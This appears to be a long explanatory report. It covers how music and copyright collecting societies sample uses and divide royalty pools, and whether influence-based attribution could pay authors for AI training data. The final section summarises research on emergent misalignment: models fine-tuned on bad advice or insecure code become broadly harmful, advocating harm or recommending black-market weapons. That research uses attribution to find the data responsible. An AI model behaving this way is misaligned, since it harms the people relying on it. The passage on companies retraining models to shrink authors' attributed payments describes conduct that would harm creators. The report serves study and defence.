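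Some royalties never reach the owners of the works that were used. Screenrights holds unclaimed royalties for four years, or six at most, and then returns them to the general pool. Copyright Agency now adds its unclaimed school money to annual payments for artists and writers. PRS for Music sets nothing aside for uses it can't match, and pays any later claims from the next year's revenue. These rules tend to move money from obscure works to well-documented ones, even if the usage data are perfect.

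### Full reports and samples

PRS for Music prefers a *census*, paying for every recorded use. If that is too expensive, it takes a sample of actual uses. If a good sample is also too expensive, it uses *distribution by analogy*, dividing the pool according to data on a similar, better-recorded use. The table shows how much of PRS's revenue each method covers. "Public performance" includes concerts and music played in pubs, shops and other venues.

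| Revenue | Census | Sample | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Public performance | 30% | 9% | 61% |

An older, undated version of the PRS for Music policy gave 29%, 18% and 53% for public performance. Sampling's share has therefore fallen, with most of the difference going to analogy, even though recognition software can now identify songs. PRS for Music says this software can be very accurate but also very expensive, and that full accuracy could sometimes cost more than the licence brings in.

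A census is practical for a pop concert because one fee covers one event, and the organiser or the band's management can send in the set list. For broadcasters, the required number of sampled days depends on how much money is at stake:

| Minimum days sampled per year | Television channel's revenue | Radio station's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Up to £15,000 | Up to £50,000 |
| 8 | | £50,000–£100,000 |
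| 10 | £15,000–£30,000 | |
| 16 | | £100,000–£200,000 |
| 32 | | £200,000–£500,000 |
| 37 | £30,000–£60,000 | |
| 91 | £60,000–£100,000 | |
| 181 | £100,000–£200,000 | |
| 365 | Over £200,000 | Over £750,000 |

PRS for Music picks the sample days at random, spread over the four quarters. At the lowest rate, a song that a station plays on only one day of the year has about a 1 in 91 chance of being sampled. Many stations exceed these minimums because recognition software tracks their music, though often not their advertisements. For radio stations that bring in less than £5,000 a year, the society processes no data and uses an analogy instead.

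Screenrights also bases the number of days it samples on the money available. Suppose a retransmitted television channel has A$50,000 to share among the 12,000 or more programs it shows in a year. That is about A$4 per program, which Screenrights considers too little to distribute. If it decides that A$1,000 is a sensible amount for one day's programs, it samples 50 days.

Societies use surveys where customers keep no regular logs. PRS for Music pays a market research company to make about 1,000 visits a year to pubs, clubs and hotels where musicians play other people's songs. Before Copyright Agency's school survey stopped, researchers recorded photocopying, printing and scanning at 32 schools every term, according to the agency's *Changes introduced in 2020 to schools hardcopy survey* (2019). In New Zealand, Copyright Licensing's *Knowing what is copied* tells licence holders that most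 of them will be surveyed less than once in five years. Universities there report electronically instead.

Digital records can replace a survey, but they may measure something slightly different. Screenrights now pays for educational use according to which programs institutions stream from resource centres, the services that supply them with recordings. It treats an institution's first stream of a program in a twelve-month period as evidence of copying and ignores repeats. The 40 million records are far more detailed than any survey, but they are still only a proxy for what teachers copy and share.

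### Dividing a pool by analogy

PRS for Music thinks a sample can't represent the background music in pubs, because the music is too varied and too expensive to record. Researchers still visit some pubs and note what is playing, but the society doesn't pay royalties directly on those songs. Instead, it looks for the mix of broadcast stations that best resembles the songs in the survey, and divides the money from pubs according to those stations' logs.

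As a simplified example, suppose 60% of the songs in surveyed pubs are current hits and 40% are old rock songs. Station A plays 80% hits and 20% rock, and Station B plays 20% hits and 80% rock. A mix of two-thirds A and one-third B matches the pubs, since $\frac{2}{3} \times 80\% + \frac{1}{3} \times 20\% = 60\%$. If the pool is £900,000, PRS for Music would distribute £600,000 according to A's log and £300,000 according to B's.

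The survey can be small because it only has to estimate the mix of stations. The logs then supply thousands of songs that the researchers never heard. But if pubs often play a folk song that neither station plays, its writer gets nothing, and visiting ten times as many pubs wouldn't change that. This is a *bias*, an error that doesn't average out, and reducing it requires a better analogy.

PRS for Music has replaced or supplemented analogies that fit badly. In 2019 it stopped using general radio logs for fitness classes, because the music in classes was too different, and switched to data from a company that supplies music to gyms. South Asian restaurants have their own survey, which determines payments directly. For DJ events without recognition equipment, researchers survey the songs played. Songs they hear at least three times get a share based on that survey, and an analogy determines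 the rest.

IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, recognises the same problem with unusual music. For public performance, its *Standard Distribution Principles for Music Licensing Companies* (2018) ranks reports from venues first, then recognition software, data from background music suppliers, and finally radio. IFPI considers radio broadly similar to what most venues play, but warns that some venues play specialist music.

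Copyright Agency has had to rely on less direct evidence since its school survey stopped in March 2020. For its May 2026 payment, the agency still uses survey records from 2019 and early 2020. It adds titles that teachers named in questionnaires, titles from a pilot in seven schools, and new textbooks and popular library books that schools may not have copied. Most added titles get the median weight of a title in past surveys, with adjustments for some that teachers or schools reported often.

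A median weight lets new books share in the money, but it probably overpays for books that nobody copied and underpays for the most copied ones. Copyright Agency tells its members that it classes lists of available works as "indicative data" and aims for the best data it can get at a reasonable cost. For government copying, its 2026 rules favour recent titles and those written for people who work in government (Copyright Agency, 2026). These are reasonable ways to guess at use that nobody observed.

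### Weighting the records

Uses in a sample don't all represent the same number of uses outside it. Suppose there are 100 large schools and 900 small ones, and a society surveys ten of each. Each large school in the survey stands for 10 schools, and each small one for 90. Teachers at the large schools made 500 copies of Book A, and teachers at the small schools made 200 copies of Book B:

| | Copies in the survey | Weight | Estimated copies in all schools | Share |
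|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 22% |
| Book B | 200 | 90 | 18,000 | 78% |

Without weights, Book A would get 71% of the money. In general, if school $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of being in the survey and made $y_i$ copies of a work, the estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in \text{survey}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each school contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $y_i$. The estimated total is therefore right on average, even if the society is more likely to survey some schools than others. But every school must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for schools that could never be surveyed.

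Surveying large and small schools separately is called *stratification*. It prevents the society from selecting far too many large schools, or none, by chance. PRS for Music stratifies its visits to live events by revenue, and Copyright Licensing takes account of location, size and enrolment. Stratification reduces error most when the groups use different works. It helps much less with a book that only one small school uses.

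Large weights also magnify the effect of unusual records on payments. If a teacher at one small school makes 1,000 copies of a poem for a festival, a weight of 90 means they count as 90,000. Screenrights can remove such "exceptional use" from its survey data and pay for it separately. This makes payments steadier, but the society must judge which uses are exceptional, and removing genuine high counts can bias the results.

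### Why rare works get paid erratically

A correct average doesn't mean that each payment is correct. Suppose a society samples $n$ uses at random, and a work accounts for a share $p$ of all use. The *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

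The precision of a payment therefore depends on $np$, the number of times the work should appear in the sample. With 10,000 sampled uses and a pool of £1 million:

| Share of all use | Expected appearances | Correct payment | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | £10,000 | About 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | £1,000 | About 32% |
| 0.01% | 1 | £100 | About 100% |

The owner of the most used work usually gets between £9,000 and £11,000. The owner of the least used work has a 37% chance of getting nothing, a 37% chance of the correct £100, an 18% chance of £200 and an 8% chance of £300 or more. These payments average £100, so the division is unbiased. The society also pays out the whole £1 million every time, because whatever some owners lose by chance goes to others.

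Cutting the error for the rarest work to 10% would take a million sampled uses, a hundred times as many. For most pools, that would probably cost more than the extra accuracy is worth to the owners of rare works.

Much of this luck averages out over a large catalogue. If a publisher has a hundred works that each account for 0.01% of use, its income has a relative standard error of only about 10%, compared with 100% for a writer with one such work. Averaging over three independent years of sampling would reduce the writer's error to 58% if use stayed the same, but it wouldn't help a song that is popular for only one season.

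The figures above assume that each sampled use is independent, but surveys often select whole schools or whole days. A class set of 30 photocopies counts as 30 uses but results from one teacher's decision. Copyright Agency's old survey covered 32 schools a term, or 128 over a four-term year. A book used by one school in 500 had a 77% chance of not appearing in that year's survey. If one surveyed school did use it, and all schools had copied equally, the book would have received about four times its correct share. Recording more photocopies at the same 128 schools would not have reduced either error.

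### Complaints about sampling

When rightsholders complain that a sample missed their works, societies usually reply that a census would cost too much, but some also let rightsholders report the missing uses themselves. If a television program wasn't in Screenrights' retransmission sample, its owner can submit evidence of the broadcast and claim what a census would have paid, unless they received a payment from the sample for another program that year. This helps owners whom the sample missed completely, but Screenrights doesn't take money back from those who were overpaid by chance, so the payments are no longer strictly unbiased.

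PRS for Music made a larger change for musicians who perform their own songs in pubs and clubs. Its live survey used to cover them, but after a review in 2010 the society's board decided that asking them to report their own set lists was more accurate. The survey now targets covers of other people's songs. PRS pays a flat amount for each valid gig claim, from the same revenue that funds the survey payments. It checks that the venue had a licence and spot-checks that gigs took place. This works well for musicians who keep records and know about the scheme, but songwriters can't report strangers' performances if they never hear about them.

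Sampling also gives people a reason to cheat, because one extra play at a sampled venue can count as hundreds. IFPI therefore recommends keeping the list of sampled discos secret. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the sample, though IFPI also asks societies to publish how they select radio stations.

Schools and universities complain about the work the surveys involve and about what counts as a use. In *Copyright Agency Ltd v University of Adelaide* (1999), the Copyright Tribunal of Australia considered whether the person making a copy should decide if it needed a licence or was allowed without payment, and whether to invite competing bids to run the survey. A larger sample would not have settled either question.

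The dispute over Australian schools has lasted much longer than the parties planned. In 2017 they agreed on a September 2020 deadline for developing methods that would take less of teachers' time. Copyright Agency went to the tribunal in May 2021. By 2023, both sides wanted to sample schools' copying machines and digital teaching systems but disagreed about how to collect the data, according to Copyright Agency's *Update on data collection from school sector* (2023). The new system still wasn't in place for the May 2026 payment.

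### Estimating value instead of use

So far, the main difficulty has been counting uses, and simple rules have set the value of each one. Screenrights, for example, gives most educational programs 10 points per minute, but news, series and sport only 3. Cable royalties in the United States raise the opposite problem. Finding out which programs a station broadcast is relatively easy, but deciding what they were worth is hard.

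According to the Copyright Royalty Board, American cable operators have been allowed since 1976 to carry broadcast stations without permission from each program's owner. Operators that carry a station outside its local area pay royalties based on their gross receipts. The owners submit claims each July, and the board's judges divide the money. In *Distribution of Cable Royalty Funds* (2019), the judges allocated the royalties for 2010 to 2013 among six groups of claimants.

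Cable operators buy whole stations, so there is no separate price for the baseball games or the films on them. One response is the Bortz survey, which asks operators to divide an imaginary budget among types of program. If sport takes up 5% of a station's hours but operators say they would spend 30% of the budget on it, sport would get 5% of a pool split according to hours and 30% of one split according to the survey.

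The groups disagree about whether such answers are good evidence. In the dispute over the 2004 and 2005 royalties, the Program Suppliers, who own films and series, argued that the Bortz survey did not measure relative market value. They pointed to how little live team sport the stations showed and offered their own survey of cable subscribers. For the 2010 to 2013 royalties, the Joint Sports Claimants asked an expert to test the Bortz results against what operators actually did in the market. That is a better check than repeating the question, because operators may not pay what they say they would. Weighting and larger samples can reduce errors in the sample, but they can't show that operators' answers amount to a market price.

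American judges have also considered the Shapley value, the rule for sharing joint proceeds that data Shapley uses. The *Phonorecords III* case set the royalties that music streaming services paid songwriters and music publishers from 2018 to 2022. Economists for both sides offered analyses based on Shapley's rule, and the judges used these when they raised the main rate in steps from 10.5% to 15.1% of a service's revenue. They kept that final rate after an appeals court sent the decision back.

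Economists can all use the Shapley value and still disagree, because it doesn't determine whether to group the rightsholders together or how many competing services to include. Suppose songs, recordings and a streaming service together earn 90, and nothing if any one of them is missing. Each has a Shapley value of 30, so songwriters and record companies get 60 between them. If they are treated as a single player, they get only 45. If they remain separate but there are two identical services, either of which could earn the full 90, the songs and recordings get 37.5 each and the services get 7.5 each.

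## Can attribution divide a royalty pool better than a survey?

A researcher who visits a pub can write down which songs it plays. An AI company can record everything its model writes, but it can't tell from that record which training documents contributed. To pay authors for their influence on a model's output, someone has to estimate that influence.

### What the methods measure

The table compares three kinds of attribution with the surveys that collecting societies use:

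| | Influence functions | Data Shapley | Retrieval | Sample survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Effect on an output of giving a document slightly less weight in training | A document's average contribution to collections of every size | Similarity between a document and an output | How often people used a work |
| Unit paid | Document, or an owner's documents together | Document or owner | Matching passage | Recorded use |
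| Main error | Bias from the approximations | Training noise, and arbitrary values for tiny collections | Matches that had no effect, and causes that don't match | Chance, plus bias if the survey can't reach some users |
| Can anyone state the error? | Only by retraining, so far on small models | The sampling error, but not the rest | No, because similarity is not an estimate of influence | The sampling error, from the survey itself |
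| Who can check it? | Someone with the weights and the training data | Someone who can retrain the model | Anyone with the training text | The society, or anyone who repeats the survey |

A survey counts something observable, so a society that visited every pub would know the right answer, and statisticians can work out how far a random sample will typically be from it. Attribution estimates an unobserved causal effect, and checking the estimate means retraining the model on different data, which no one has done for a frontier model. Researchers also disagree on whether the right answer is the leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value or something else.

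An AI company could still sample its outputs, score each one and calculate a sampling error. But this would only measure how far the sample is from the scores that the same method would give to all the outputs. Suppose a publisher really contributes 2% of the value of a model's outputs, and the attribution method gives it 3% on average. From a pool of £1 million, the publisher should get £20,000. If its score varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the payments look like this:

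| Outputs scored | Average payment | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £30,000 | £10,000 |
| 10,000 | £30,000 | £1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | £30,000 | £100 |

Scoring more outputs makes the payment steadier, but it stays £10,000 too high.

Surveys can have the same problem. For example, a society that assumes pubs play the same music as radio stations can underpay the folk songs that pubs play. But the society can send someone to the pubs where it suspects this assumption is wrong. A survey is also simpler than attribution because it only counts uses, and simple rules then set their value. People can check a survey, which is its advantage over attribution, but that doesn't mean it measures what a work is worth to a model.

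### Dividing a million pounds

The choice of rule can matter as much as the accuracy of the estimates. Take the three sources from the data Shapley example, where A and B are duplicates and all three together are worth 10. Even if the developer knows every value exactly, a pool of £1 million can go to very different people:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, paid as measured | £0 | £0 | £400,000 |
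| Leave-one-out, scaled up to use the whole pool | £0 | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Shapley value | £300,000 | £300,000 | £400,000 |
| Equal shares | £333,333 | £333,333 | £333,333 |

Leave-one-out either leaves £600,000 unpaid or gives everything to C's owner, although most of the value came from text that A and B both contain. Equal shares come fairly close to the Shapley values here without any calculation, but that is partly luck. If C added nothing to the model, its Shapley value would be zero, but its owner would still get a third of the pool under equal shares.

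A real attribution method would only estimate the Shapley values. Suppose it underestimates the credit for repeated text by half. This kind of error is plausible because EK-FAC found a smaller fraction of the relevant documents when many of them stated the same fact. A and B would then score 1.5 each instead of 3, so their owners would get about £214,000 each and C's owner would get about £571,000. That is £171,000 too much for C's owner, whereas equal shares would pay them only £67,000 too little. In this example, attribution does worse than equal shares once it underestimates repeated text by more than about 24%.

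However, equal shares are more vulnerable to copying. If A's owner submits a second copy and nobody notices, the owner gets £500,000 under equal shares and £400,000 under the Shapley value. A music society can limit this because it keeps a register of works and their owners, but the web has no such register.

### What music licences do now

Music societies have gone furthest in trying to use attribution for payments. STIM, which represents more than 100,000 Swedish songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a licence for AI companies in 2025. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, licensees must use neutral, third-party technology to trace each output to the works that influenced it. STIM's preferred provider is Sureel. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. STIM deliberately began with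 two startups and a limited repertoire.

Licensees pay both for training and for the music their models generate, and STIM divides these payments differently. It splits the training money equally among the works in the licence, so a songwriter with 200 licensed works gets 200 times as much as a songwriter with one, however popular the works are. STIM plans to divide the money for generated music among the works that attribution identifies as influences. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, it will instead divide the money according to how the AI service used the works in its training data.

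STIM calls attribution relatively new and untested, and initially requires licensees to submit monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. But the launch announcement promises revenues that people can audit in real time. An auditor could confirm that the payments match the attribution scores, but checking that the scores match the works' real influence would require retraining the model.

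The German society GEMA has concentrated on how much AI companies should pay. GEMA's *Two components* describes a licence model from September 2024, in which GEMA asks for 30% of a provider's net income from generative AI, including subscriptions, with a minimum royalty that depends on how much the AI model generates. For later uses of the generated music, such as background music, GEMA asks for at least as much as human-written music would earn. The description does not cover how to divide the money among works.

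The Canadian society SOCAN began working with the company Musical AI in July 2026. Musical AI's software estimates the influence of recordings and their underlying compositions separately, which matters because they often have different owners. The two organisations are still exploring how to use these estimates, and Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) stresses that the partnership doesn't yet create a royalty system.

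Warner Music Group has bought Sureel, Houghton (2026) reported in *Music Tech News* in June. Sureel is to remain a standalone platform that serves all labels, publishers and writers. But Warner owns music that could earn money from Sureel's scores, so STIM may now need better evidence that its preferred provider is neutral.

### When a fixed fee works better than a royalty

A royalty based on inaccurate scores gives creators an income that rises and falls partly by chance. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, work out how accurate attribution must be before a music platform should pay this way instead of paying a fixed fee. Their measure of accuracy is *informativeness*:

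$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the true contribution of a creator's whole catalogue, and $\hat a$ is the measured contribution. Informativeness is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, divided by the variance of $\hat a$. It is therefore the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the measured one. If the slope is 0.2, a measured contribution 10 points higher predicts a true contribution only 2 points higher.

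When the errors are random and unrelated to the true contribution, informativeness depends only on the *signal-to-noise ratio* $S$, which is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the errors:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{S}{1+S}.$$

The royalty rate that Zhang and colleagues derive is $\mathcal{I}/\alpha$, limited to between 0 and 1. The number $\alpha$ measures how much the creator dislikes an unsteady income. The rate is the share of the revenue attributed to the catalogue that the platform passes on, and it comes on top of a fixed fee. For $\alpha = 2$, the formula gives:

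| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 2.4% |

The bottom row is about where the typical catalogue stood in their audio experiment.

The formula gives a positive royalty because Zhang and colleagues add a value judgement to the platform's profit goal, that payments should follow contributions. If the platform only wants to maximise its profit, the best royalty is zero even with perfect attribution, because royalties make creators' income unsteady and the platform would have to raise their fixed fee to keep them. The result therefore doesn't imply that companies will choose royalties once attribution improves.

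They also consider a version in which royalties encourage creators to put in more effort. The best rate is then about 98% for the creators they examine. But this version assumes that attribution is right on average, and it has little bearing on recordings that already exist.

They tested attribution on two kinds of music model. For each catalogue, they fine-tuned the model again without it and measured how the loss on generated music changed. They then compared these changes with the attribution scores:

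| | Audio | Melodies and chords |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Audio Open | Anticipatory Music Transformer |
| Catalogues | 22 | 100 |
| Generated pieces | 200 | 500 per model |
| Attribution methods | EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a relative of TRAK | LoGra and TRAK |
| Catalogues with scores accurate enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee | At most 1 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 2$, even the one audio catalogue, a set of 31 classical tracks, dropped out. It had qualified only with D-TRAK and a less risk-averse creator. For that catalogue, higher EK-FAC scores went with *lower* true contributions, as they did for 6 of the 22 catalogues overall. The same was true of D-TRAK for 3 catalogues.

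EK-FAC and D-TRAK had similar rank correlations with the true effects, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. For the melodies and chords, LoGra's and TRAK's scores differed by a factor of about ten trillion. Dividing a fixed pool in proportion to the scores removes any scale factor that applies to every catalogue. It doesn't correct a method that exaggerates some catalogues more than others, which can happen even when the rank correlation is good.

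These results may somewhat understate how well attribution works. Each catalogue had only one retrained model, so some of the apparent error could come from chance differences between training runs. Both experiments also used the leave-one-out effect as the ground truth, which gives little credit to catalogues that resemble each other. Still, the shortfall is large. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to increase 25- to 40-fold to recover half of what inaccurate attribution loses.

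Competition may not bring that improvement quickly. In their model of platforms competing for exclusive licences, a platform with worse attribution than the leader gains nothing from improving its attribution until it overtakes the leader.

Informativeness can also guide the division of a fixed pool. Suppose the average work in a pool should get £10,000, and attribution gives one work £30,000. If informativeness is 0.05 and applies equally across works, the best estimate of what this work should get is

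$$£10{,}000 + 0.05 \times (£30{,}000 - £10{,}000) = £11{,}000.$$

At the accuracy in the audio experiment, a society that used attribution sensibly would therefore pay almost equal shares.

However, fixed fees can differ between creators. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a platform offers everyone the same terms, the creators with the best alternatives leave first. These tend to be those with the most distinctive styles, whose work the platform can't replace with a mixture of everyone else's. A society that pays the same for every work could likewise lose its most successful songwriters to direct deals with AI companies.

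### When the company paying controls the model

Even if a neutral firm calculates the scores, the AI company decides how to train the model. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) show in *FU-AUTHOR* that further training can reduce authors' share of the money. They trained a small language model on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, treating 15 as books whose authors were owed payment and five as free for the company to use. They repeated the experiment with the books divided five different ways.

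The model then continued 200 passages from the books. At each of 1,000 points in the generated text, the payment was split equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. The table shows how much of each dollar went to the authors before and after further training. "Unlearning" is training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text.

| | Original model | After training on the authors' books | After also unlearning the free books |
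|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' share under TRAK | $0.72 | $0.65 | $0.26 |
| Authors' share under LoGra | $0.72 | $0.67 | $0.60 |
| Accuracy at predicting the authors' books | 68.1% | 60.5% | 48.4% |
| Generated passages matched to the right book by GPT-4o | 67.4% | 82.4% | 82.1% |

With both kinds of training, the authors' share fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The worst-affected author lost 89% under TRAK. Training on the authors' books alone cut their share by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra.

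The likely reason is that gradients shrink as a model learns a text and grow as it forgets one, and the scores tend to rise and fall with them. So authors can lose money because a model has learned their books more thoroughly.

Keating and colleagues argue that the company keeps the value of the authors' work while paying less for it, since the generated passages sounded more like the right book. But the model also became much worse at predicting those books, perhaps because it had memorised passages. A company that sells a general assistant would hardly accept a fall in accuracy from 68% to 48% to save on royalties. It would also have to justify making its model forget free books. The smaller cuts from further training alone are more worrying in practice, because they could happen without anyone intending them.

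The model had only about 11 million parameters and predicted text one character at a time, so the cuts could be larger or smaller in a commercial model. The experiment also didn't include methods such as TrackStar that compare only the direction of gradients, which might make them less affected by changes in gradient size.

An equal payment per book would have given the authors 75 cents of each dollar both before and after the extra training. People can cheat on surveys too, but a pub can't change its songwriters' shares without playing different music or hiding what it plays. Under attribution, the company can change the shares by changing its model, even if the data and the scoring rules stay the same.

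Creators who report their own scores could also manipulate them. Zhang and colleagues show that a creator who dislikes risk would gain by reporting steadier scores with the same average. They conclude that someone other than the creator must calculate or supervise the scores. Given Keating and colleagues' experiment, a licence might also need to specify which version of the model to score, or require a comparison of scores from several versions.

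### Paying authors without tracing their influence

Given these problems, several proposals would make AI companies pay authors collectively without tracing outputs. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that companies selling access to AI models in the European Union pay a percentage of that revenue into a single fund. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed part would go to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

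In return, rightsholders could no longer forbid training on publicly available content, though they could put their work behind a paywall and license it separately. The main argument for the fund is that individual licences mostly connect the largest developers with the largest publishers, leaving out individual authors and small developers. Those Open Future consulted included two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. AI developers would gain legal certainty, but the percentage they would have to pay is undecided.

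An economic study for the European Parliament (2025) found that a compulsory licence, with a royalty rate set by a public authority, was best for welfare under most of the assumptions tested. Voluntary licensing did worse because clearing rights is expensive and too many owners may withhold their work.

Dividing the money without attribution can also keep more people in the scheme. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside AI-generated work trained on both. If the creators share AI revenue equally, the one with lower-quality work stays even when her data improve the AI very little. If payment depends on contribution, her share may not cover the cost of taking part. Paying for training data can raise creators' incomes in this model, but it also leads the platform to raise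 the price of human work, and the lower-quality creator loses all her direct sales.

The usual objection to collective payment is that it would cost too much to run. Samuelson, a copyright scholar, assesses its feasibility in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *At the boundary*, an overview of the journal's papers on law and AI, highlights her argument that the transaction costs are prohibitive. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, lists objections from one of her earlier articles: there could be billions of creators, administration could use up most of the money, and many works have owners who can't be found.

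If a fund of £1 billion covered a billion documents, the average payment would be £1 before costs. By comparison, PRS for Music searches by hand for a work's owner only if the use is worth at least £3. Better attribution would not raise that average payment, because it only moves money between documents. Paying publishers for whole catalogues would be much cheaper, but they might not pass the money on to creators. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, analysed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to companies that gather and resell data, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero.

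Stephens nevertheless expects collective licensing to become normal for AI, and points out that collecting societies have already begun to adapt their licences. But most of his examples cover employees who put copyrighted material into AI tools, rather than the training of models. Employee use is a much easier problem, since a company knows who its employees are and can survey what they copy.

Sag, a law professor, objects that works can't be reliably traced through a model, and that each work's marginal contribution is close to zero. The first objection is a good reason not to pay by attribution, but it doesn't rule out equal shares or payment by analogy. The second applies only to the effect of leaving out one work at a time, and the effect of leaving out a whole group can be large. Near-zero marginal contributions support very small payments per work, which brings back the problem of administrative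 costs.

A compulsory scheme also faces legal objections. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* warns that such a scheme could leave authors with a claim to payment but no power to refuse. It might also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions to authors' rights only in limited cases. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, favour voluntary collective licences, which avoid that difficulty but leave out anyone who doesn't join. Their paper was published by the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences.

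A collecting society could also survey the training data itself. It would draw documents at random from the full dataset, identify their owners, and pay each owner according to their share of the sample. The society could state the sampling error of each payment, as it can for photocopies and songs. The survey would measure what the developer used and not what influenced the outputs, but another team could repeat it to check the result.

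Attribution could still help set the value of different kinds of text. Much as Screenrights weights programs by type, a collecting society might give textbooks more points per word than forum posts if models depend more on textbooks. Developers could test such weights by retraining smaller models without any text of a given type. The survey would then count each owner's documents.

All of this depends on access to the training data. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, examined 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents and found no general duty for developers to tell authors that their works had been used for training. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* proposes a new right that would require developers to license content before training, with audits of what goes into a model instead of attempts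 to trace what comes out. Where nobody can access the data, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) recommends basing payments on an independent valuation.

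## What has attribution found when used to trace unsafe behaviour?

Developers investigating their own model have its training data, and can test a suspected cause by retraining if the model is small enough. Many published tests of attribution on unsafe behaviour use *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it harmful in general. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025, when a model they had trained to write insecure code also began to advocate harming people. Others have since produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and career advice. Emergent misalignment is convenient for testing attribution because researchers add the bad data themselves, so they know where the harm came from.

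### Which bad advice does the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether all bad examples contribute equally to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. The questions ranged from what the model would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. Another model graded the replies from 0 to 9, and a reply below 3 counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned replies from under 5% to about 45%.

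Their query contrasted the model's worse replies to each question with its better ones. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples, removed a fifth of them, and retrained 12 times with different seeds and data orders. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads only the text:

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
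| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Retraining confirmed that the ranking is informative, including in the middle. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on each tenth of the ranked data, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 40 percentage points higher than the least influential tenth.

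But removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model. The examples largely have the same effect as each other, like the thousand statements about Warsaw. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of it.

The rankings also differed between models. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores.

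The researchers could not explain why some examples mattered more. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the model's behaviour less than choosing them by influence.

If harmless examples are mixed in, simply reading the data can work better than calculating influence. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it considered most responsible for the misalignment:

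| Method | Financial advice removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe, a simple classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

Each rate comes from about 800 replies, so chance could explain the difference between EK-FAC and random removal. In a similar half-and-half mixture, Paulo and colleagues' EK-FAC scores ranked a bad example above a good one about 92% of the time. Their contrasting query may partly explain this result.

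WildGuard recognised harmful text more than 99.9% of the time, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did. Recognising harmful text is a different task from estimating how much harm it does. A developer who finds a batch of dangerous advice would presumably delete all of it, without needing to know which examples were worst.

### Attributing a direction inside the model

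A harmful reply can also contain harmless content. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), someone asked a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B how to get revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon, but it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the reply to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and dining. The paper's proposed method, also called Concept Influence, traced it to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

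As a model reads a text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Some directions in this space correspond to a trait such as "evil". Researchers can find such a direction by comparing activations on prompts that bring out the trait with activations on prompts that bring out its opposite. Concept Influence uses the strength of that direction as the query:

$$f_v(x) = v^\top a(x),$$

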